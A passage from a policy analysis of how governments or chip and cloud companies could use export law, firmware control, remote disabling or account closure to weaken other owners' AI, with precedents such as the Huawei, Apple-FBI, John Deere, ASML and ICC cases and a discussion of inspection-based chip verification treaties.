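**Stopping updates.** Export law covers software as well as chips. When Commerce put Huawei on its list of restricted companies in 2019, American companies needed permission to send it products and software covered by the export rules. Commerce then issued a temporary licence that let them keep updating existing Huawei phones, but allowed it to expire in August 2020. If Commerce put the ministry on the same list, Nvidia could probably not send it new closed firmware without a licence. The rules generally don't cover software published for anyone to copy and share,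 so the open part of Nvidia's driver might remain available.

The government would have to find that the ministry threatened American security or foreign policy interests. That test is broad, but it would be difficult to apply to every hospital in a country without a rule against the whole country. Export rules already forbid Nvidia, like anyone else, to service an item it knows was exported illegally.

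**Ending support.** The Commerce Department can restrict help from American citizens and companies only when the help is for certain uses, such as weapons and foreign military intelligence. Support for chips that read hospital scans would not fall under those uses. In 2022 the department used this power to require a licence for American help to advanced Chinese chip factories, and American equipment makers withdrew engineers from some of them.

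The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is broader. It lets a president who has declared a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat block many dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. In 2024 the Treasury used emergency powers to bar Americans from providing people in Russia with IT support and cloud services for certain business software. That would be a precedent for a similar order against support for accelerators in another country.

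In 2020 the Trump administration tried to use the law to stop American app stores from offering or updating the Chinese-owned app TikTok. A federal judge blocked the ban because the law protects the exchange of information and personal communications. The newspaper might make a similar argument if an order against its neocloud stopped the paper from publishing, although chip firmware is further from speech than a video app is.

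The closest precedent for requiring a chipmaker to change its firmware is the 2016 dispute between Apple and the FBI. A court ordered Apple to help the FBI get into a dead attacker's iPhone by writing software that removed the phone's protections against guessing the passcode. The phone would run the software only if Apple signed it. Apple refused, arguing among other things that the government could not force it to write code. The FBI then found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so no higher court decided the question. In a separate case in New York, a judge had refused to order Apple to unlock a phone.

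An order to Nvidia would have a different legal basis but raise the same problem. The emergency powers law allows the president to "direct and compel" certain dealings in foreign property, and a foreign hospital's chip is foreign property. The government could argue that this includes making Nvidia sign firmware that disables the chip. Nvidia could reply that the law's wording covers transactions and doesn't let the president order a company to make a harmful product. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the same law does not authorise tariffs, which suggests the justices would be wary of finding another major power in its general wording. No court has ruled on an order to disable customers' chips.

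The Defense Production Act, which Congress must periodically renew, lets a president put government orders ahead of a company's other work. Presidents have used it to obtain goods for national defence and emergencies. Using it to make Nvidia disable products it had already sold would be a new and doubtful application.

For new chips, the Commerce Department could take a less confrontational approach and refuse export licences for any that lack a shutdown function. Nvidia would not be ordered to write anything, but it would lose the sales if it chose not to build one. Commerce has already imposed security and reporting conditions on sales to G42 and Humain in the Gulf. It has not publicly made a shutdown function a condition of any sale, and no court has considered whether it could.

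## Could a firm or state use this leverage against AI that others run?

American law gives a president several ways to cut foreign chip owners off from Nvidia, but none clearly covers shutting down chips they already have. Whether anyone would use such powers to weaken other people's AI also depends on what they would gain and lose, and how easily the target could escape. Political scientists have studied the same problem in banking and the internet.

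### Power over a hub

Many global networks grow around a few hubs, because each newcomer gains most by joining whatever others already use. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that a government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it and shut others out. They call the first the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could observe every inmate, and the second the chokepoint effect.

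One of their two main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative through which banks send each other payment instructions. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by one New York bank. By 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it. Iranian banks lost access in 2012, after European governments agreed on sanctions under American pressure.

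To use its authority over a hub, a government needs laws and agencies through which it can give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could collect enormous amounts of data from internet companies but had no institution that could make them cut other countries off. For AI chips, the situation is nearly the reverse. Export controls can stop a sale almost overnight, as they did with the H20, but officials often don't know where chips are after they leave the first buyer. The Chip Security Act would help them find out.

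Governments must cooperate to use this leverage when the supply chain's hubs are in several countries. The United States needs Dutch help to restrict ASML's most advanced machines, and most of TSMC's factories are in Taiwan. Nvidia's signing key belongs to one company under one government, so using firmware as leverage would require fewer parties to cooperate.

Farrell and Newman give oil as an example of a market with no hub, because it has so many sellers that nobody controls a single point. AI chips are at the other extreme. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. By comparison, each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between six and 59 manufacturers.

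Farrell and Newman write mostly about states. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, says any "actor" can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage, a broader definition that would include Nvidia.

### The four levers compared

Refusing new chips, withholding support and disabling chips are chokepoint powers, and observing is a panopticon power. In the table, "Washington" means the US government.

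| | Refusing new chips | Withholding updates and support | Observing | Disabling or slowing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can order it? | The maker or Washington | The maker or Washington | The maker, and Washington if the Chip Security Act passes | The licence issuer, or a government that can compel it |
| Who can carry it out? | The maker and its distributors | The maker and its service partners | The maker, cloud companies and inspectors | The issuer, if chips needed operating licences |
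| How fast does it bite? | One to two years | Months to years | It does no direct harm | Days to months |
| Does the target notice? | Yes, at the next order | Yes, when a fix or part fails to arrive | Often not | Yes, when the chips stop |
| Does it work on offline chips? | Yes | Yes, but they need fewer security fixes | Inspections do, pings don't | Expiring licences do, remote commands don't |
| What does it cost whoever uses it? | Lost sales, but few while chips are scarce | Customers' trust, and machines left open to hackers | Little | Probably the most, because every other customer would fear the same |

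The existing levers are slow, which makes domination harder. An actor that relied on refusing sales would have to keep refusing for a year or two before a rival's share of world computing power became very small. Meanwhile, the rival could rent computing power, smuggle chips, negotiate or retaliate.

Observing does little harm by itself, but it makes the other levers more precise. It is still mostly manual. Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*, by Kit Conklin, noted in 2025 that BIS had one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia. Conklin expects that automatic location checks would give BIS millions of data points a day, and that it would need more staff to handle them.

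### Stolen farm machines in Ukraine

In spring 2022 Russian troops took 27 pieces of farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. CNN reported that some of the machines travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves could not switch on the combine harvesters because someone had locked them remotely. GPS also let people in Ukraine track the machines to a particular village.

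CNN's account of the lock comes from one contact in Melitopol, whom it did not name for safety reasons. CNN did not report who sent the command. The Washington Times (2022) attributed the command to the dealership but relied on earlier media reports, so it is not independent confirmation. The sender matters because a dealer would have been protecting its own stock, whereas if the manufacturer sent the command, it could presumably also lock a machine that a farmer had paid for.

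The contact also said that the thieves could still sell the harvesters for parts, and that they seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock. A remote lock may therefore not hold for long against people who have the machine and plenty of time. It works better against an ordinary owner, who would lose the harvest while looking for a way around it.

Few people would object to locking stolen harvesters, and a lock on smuggled chips could win support for the same reason. The harvester case shows that commercial equipment can have such a lock, but it is weak evidence that a maker would use one against a paying customer.

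### ASML's machines in Taiwan

Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024) concerns equipment much closer to AI chips. According to the longer version of the story in the Bangkok Post, ASML can shut off its extreme ultraviolet machines remotely as part of its regular servicing and updates. ASML told Dutch officials this when they asked what would happen in an invasion, and the Netherlands ran simulations to assess the risk.

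The report is plausible, but it relies entirely on anonymous sources, and nobody outside the companies can confirm it. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and no one has publicly demonstrated the kill switch. Mark Liu, TSMC's chairman at the time, had said in an interview that an invasion would leave the company's factories unable to operate. That doesn't confirm a kill switch, because factories that need constant supplies from abroad would stop without one.

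The same sources said the machines need so much upkeep that they would quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. A remote command would therefore save only a little time. The hospital's accelerators, by contrast, could run for years without a visit from Nvidia. Withholding support thus gives much more leverage over a chip factory than over a chip owner.

Disabling TSMC's machines would stop production of nearly all leading AI chips, including those for American companies, so it would be a poor way to weaken one rival's AI. It makes sense as a threat to an invader, who would capture a factory that didn't work.

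### The prosecutor's email account

On 6 February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and other grave offences. By May, Khan had lost access to his email and banks had frozen his accounts, according to AP's *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (2025). Court staff told AP that Microsoft had cancelled his email address. Khan moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

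Microsoft disputes part of this. In June its president, Brad Smith, said the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Techzine reported that Microsoft had stayed in contact with the court about disconnecting Khan's account. Later that month The New York Times (2025) wrote that Microsoft had suspended the account after Trump's order barred American companies from serving Khan.

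In 2026, Microsoft told the British Parliament's Business and Trade Committee that the court had decided how to respond to the sanction. It then apologised for an inaccuracy in its evidence and asked the committee to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, an extract from a report in The Register. The company still maintains that the court decided who had access.

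Both versions could be partly true, since Microsoft could go on serving the court while one person's account closed. Neither side denies that Khan lost the account because of the sanctions. If the court closed it, that is arguably stronger evidence of American leverage, because an institution in The Hague would have cut off its own prosecutor to avoid trouble with Washington.

The sanctions later covered eleven people at the court but not the court itself. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, an article from Justice Info, reports that an American company that serves a sanctioned person risks a $1 million fine, and individuals risk 20 years in prison. Companies may therefore cancel contracts that the law would let them keep. Benjamin Thorne, a law lecturer at the University of Reading, told Justice Info that the sanctions had complicated the court's work without stopping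 its investigations. AP had said in its headline that they halted the tribunal's work.

Of the three precedents, this one is the best evidence about chips, because an American order reached a foreign user through a company's ordinary service, with no need for a hidden function. But Khan lost an email account, which he replaced with a Swiss one. A ministry that lost access to new Nvidia firmware would have no similar replacement.

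### Why a threat might be enough

The ICC began to change its behaviour long before anyone cut off the whole institution. According to Justice Info, staff in the prosecutor's office spent the first months planning for Microsoft's possible departure, and Reuters reported that the court was backing up evidence for the same reason. Justice Info also reported that the office slowed down while staff worked out what might violate the sanctions. AP found that some non-governmental organisations had stopped working with the court, and that the leaders of one would not answer its emails.

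A chip owner could respond in the same way. Suppose the ministry believes that a policy carries a 5% chance of losing Nvidia's support, and that the loss would cost it $100 million. The policy's expected cost is then $5 million, and the ministry would drop it if it were worth less than that. Washington would have influenced the decision without spending anything, and perhaps without making a threat.

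Lower confidence in the supplier has the same effect as a higher chance of a cut-off. A ministry that couldn't tell what would provoke Washington might avoid anything that looked risky, including policies that Washington didn't care about. The ICC's supporters were similarly unsure what counted as providing a service, because the sanctions were broadly worded.

A common supplier also makes it possible to cut off many owners at once, which is much more dangerous than cutting them off one at a time. If only the hospital lost its chips, the ministry could lend it some computing capacity, and the newspaper could publish the story. If all three lost their chips in the same week, none could help the others.

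### Why using it might backfire

Buyers who see a supplier use its leverage look for alternatives. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables, and Germany responded by developing wireless. Farrell and Newman connect China's drive to make its own chips to the United States cutting off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, in 2018. The International Criminal Court announced in October 2025 that it would replace Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, open-source software from a German state-owned company, though it still uses Microsoft for other things.

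Chips are harder to replace than office software, because Huawei makes so few and other alternatives are years away. A government that cares about its influence in 2035 has good reason not to frighten customers, but that would hardly restrain a government that expected to win a decisive advantage within six months. This seriously weakens the claim that market reactions will prevent abuse, because supporters of diffusion worry most about a single attempt to overwhelm everyone else.

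American allies could retaliate as well as switch suppliers. Farrell and Newman expect the greatest danger to American network power to come from the defection of Western European allies, which have some control over important hubs. If the US government disabled accelerators in Dutch hospitals, the Dutch government could stop ASML from servicing machines in American chip factories. Malaysia could not retaliate in a comparable way, so the threat of retaliation would mostly protect rich allies.

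The companies that carry out an order would also lose money. If one public shutdown drove away half the buyers in Nvidia's $30 billion sovereign AI business, the company would lose about $15 billion. Conklin says the industry strongly resisted earlier proposals for geofencing and kill switches, partly because of the likely effect on international sales. Nvidia would probably fight an order in court and, if the law allowed, warn its customers, although an emergency order might forbid the warning.

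A shutdown function might also work only once. After the first use, owners would disconnect machines, freeze their firmware and demand audits, and some would pay for weaker chips without the function. Whoever controlled it would do best to save it until the stakes were very high. That makes a shutdown less likely in a trade dispute, where slower forms of pressure would be enough, but not in a crisis over superintelligence.

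A remote command would also fail against a data centre that runs offline, though an expiring licence would not.

### Clouds are already a point of control

An actor who wanted to stop other people's AI might not need to control the chips. Five American companies hold most of the world's AI computing power, and a cloud company can close a customer's account whether or not its chips have any special function. Fortune (2025) described Amazon, Google and Microsoft as dominating the European cloud market. These companies can also see their customers' payments, logins and consumption, so each can both monitor its customers (a panopticon) and cut them off (a chokepoint).

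Microsoft has used this power on its own initiative. In 2025 *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's storage and AI services. He said Microsoft had reviewed only its own business records, not the customer's files. The records showed how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and that it used AI services.

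Many readers will approve of the decision, which enforced a rule against mass surveillance. It also shows that one company, with no order from any government, could withdraw AI services from part of a state's military. Smith stressed that Microsoft, like every company, decides what to offer its customers. Switching providers is easier than replacing an entire stock of chips, but it may be hard to do quickly.

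European customers worry more about orders from Washington. Microsoft has promised to fight them in court, and in April 2025 Smith said it would make "business continuity arrangements" if it lost (Chan 2025, *Microsoft says it will 'vigorously' contest any government orders*). In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs that the company's infrastructure in the UK was "not on wheels". But even if Microsoft stays, it might obey an order from Washington affecting a data centre in England.

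Milward also told the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026) hearing that Microsoft's cloud offered about 10,000 AI services, of which 1,800 were available from models based in the UK. So British customers get more than four-fifths of these services from data centres in other countries. Even when a data centre is in the UK, its operator and chip supplier may both be American.

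The newspaper rents its machines, so a cloud company can already turn off its model, and chip-level control adds little. That control adds much more against the hospital, which bought chips so that no cloud company could turn off its model, so remote disabling would do the most damage to owners who sought that independence.

### A state abroad, a government at home, a company alone

The most realistic danger is a state using this leverage against foreign AI. The United States has the hub companies and the export control agency, and has used both before, while foreign owners have few rights in its courts. It would probably refuse supply to particular countries or attach conditions, as it has in the Gulf. Smaller states such as the Netherlands and South Korea have some of the same power.

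**A government acting against domestic rivals** has less need for chip-level levers, since it can send inspectors to a data centre or get a court order against its owner. The newspaper's own government, for example, has no power over Nvidia but could order the neocloud to close the newspaper's account. Chip-level levers would still let a government act more easily and quietly, because an issuer could act against one company by declining to renew its licences, without anyone entering a building.

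A limit on chips might also begin as a safety measure. Belfield suggests that governments could let companies accumulate huge numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight of their largest training runs. This incentive is sensible if the oversight is fair, but a government that wanted to favour one laboratory could use the same permission to hold back its competitors. Farrell and Newman note that domestic groups often resist new powers over foreigners because they fear becoming the next targets.

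**A company acting alone** would be constrained by its contracts, competition law and the risk of losing customers. Nvidia makes its money by selling to everyone, so it would gain little from weakening one customer's AI. Google has mixed interests because it sells TPUs and cloud computing to Anthropic while competing with it in AI models. If Google believed it was close to a decisive lead, it would have a motive Nvidia lacks to weaken a rival's AI. The power to disable chips would be most dangerous if held by a company that also owned a leading AI.

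### Chip checks as protection against domination

Control over chips could also help prevent domination. The balance among many owners that Zuckerberg describes would fail if one laboratory or government secretly trained a system far stronger than everyone else's. Spreading today's models doesn't prevent that. If states could check one another's largest data centres, they could agree on limits and detect secret violations. Small countries would benefit too, because they have little chance of winning an AI race.

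Scher and Thiergart describe how this might work. Inspectors would first locate the chips by counting them and installing cameras, which needs no new technology. Each data centre would then keep a record of what its chips had done. Inspectors would check the record, partly by rerunning some of the declared work, and see whether enough unexplained chip time remained for a forbidden training run.

A data centre with 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If an agreement banned training runs above 2 million chip-hours, and inspectors could account for 6 million, the remaining 1.2 million would be too little for a forbidden run in that month. Over two months, however, the unexplained time would reach 2.4 million chip-hours, enough for one. To rule out a run spread over twelve months, inspectors would have to account for about 98% of the chips' time, and more if several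 data centres could train together.

Re-running the work also requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets. Scher and Thiergart call this a tall order, but they argue that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. A treaty based on inspectors and cameras would be intrusive, but it wouldn't need a chip that anyone could turn off.

Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would check each country's rules for the most advanced AI, and only countries that met its standards could import the best chips. Members would start with unique chip numbers and a registry, then add random audits and eventually checks built into the hardware. Access to chips would give countries a reason to join, and those that cheated would lose it.

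The penalty would be much weaker against a country that designs the chips. Malaysia would lose its supply if it broke the agreement, but the United States would still have Nvidia, Google and AMD. A fair agreement would need some other penalty for Washington, such as suspending ASML's exports and TSMC's production for American companies. The Netherlands and Taiwan would have to impose it, which seems unlikely while both depend on American protection.

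The Chip Security Act does not provide this kind of mutual protection, because the June amendment excludes chips inside the United States. The act could help Washington learn whether a Malaysian data centre had lost its chips, but it would give Malaysia no information about American training runs. Conklin, who supports the act, hopes it will help a coalition of democracies to "expand Western AI dominance". That is a legitimate aim for American policy, but it is nearly the opposite of a balance among many owners.

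Chip checks could help prevent domination or enable it, depending on who receives the results, whose chips the checks cover and whether anyone can use them to stop a chip. A check that reported every large data centre, including American ones, to several governments would make secret domination harder. Adding an off-switch that one government controlled would bring back the danger.

### How much of the diffusion argument survives

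The earlier formula for diffused AI assumed that someone acting through a shared supplier, with a chance *q* of success, could stop all *n* systems. If *m* of the systems are beyond the supplier's reach, and the attacker has to defeat each of those separately with probability *p*, the chance of losing everything becomes:

*q* × *pᵐ* + (1 − *q*) × *pⁿ*

With *q* at 5%, *p* at 10% and thirty systems, the result is 5% if the supplier can reach them all. It falls to 0.5% if one system is out of reach and to 0.05% if two are. So a few owners who are independent of Nvidia restore most of the protection that diffusion offers, provided they are strong enough to resist and don't share some other weakness. The hospital's eight chips would not count, however well it protected them.

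Several strong AI owners, including Google and the users of its TPUs, are already out of reach of a decision by Nvidia's managers. But an American order to withhold new chips or updates would leave almost no strong systems out of reach except Chinese ones. The remaining protection would be a balance between two governments, which is much narrower than the balance among people and businesses that Zuckerberg describes.

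The argument holds up better today against a sudden shutdown. As far as the public evidence shows, nobody can remotely stop accelerators that people have bought and run themselves, so every large owner who can refuse a firmware update counts towards *m*. Compulsory operating licences on new chips would change this quickly. At recent growth rates, chips that need no licence would provide less than half of the world's computing power within a year, and their owners would be falling behind everyone who had accepted a licence.
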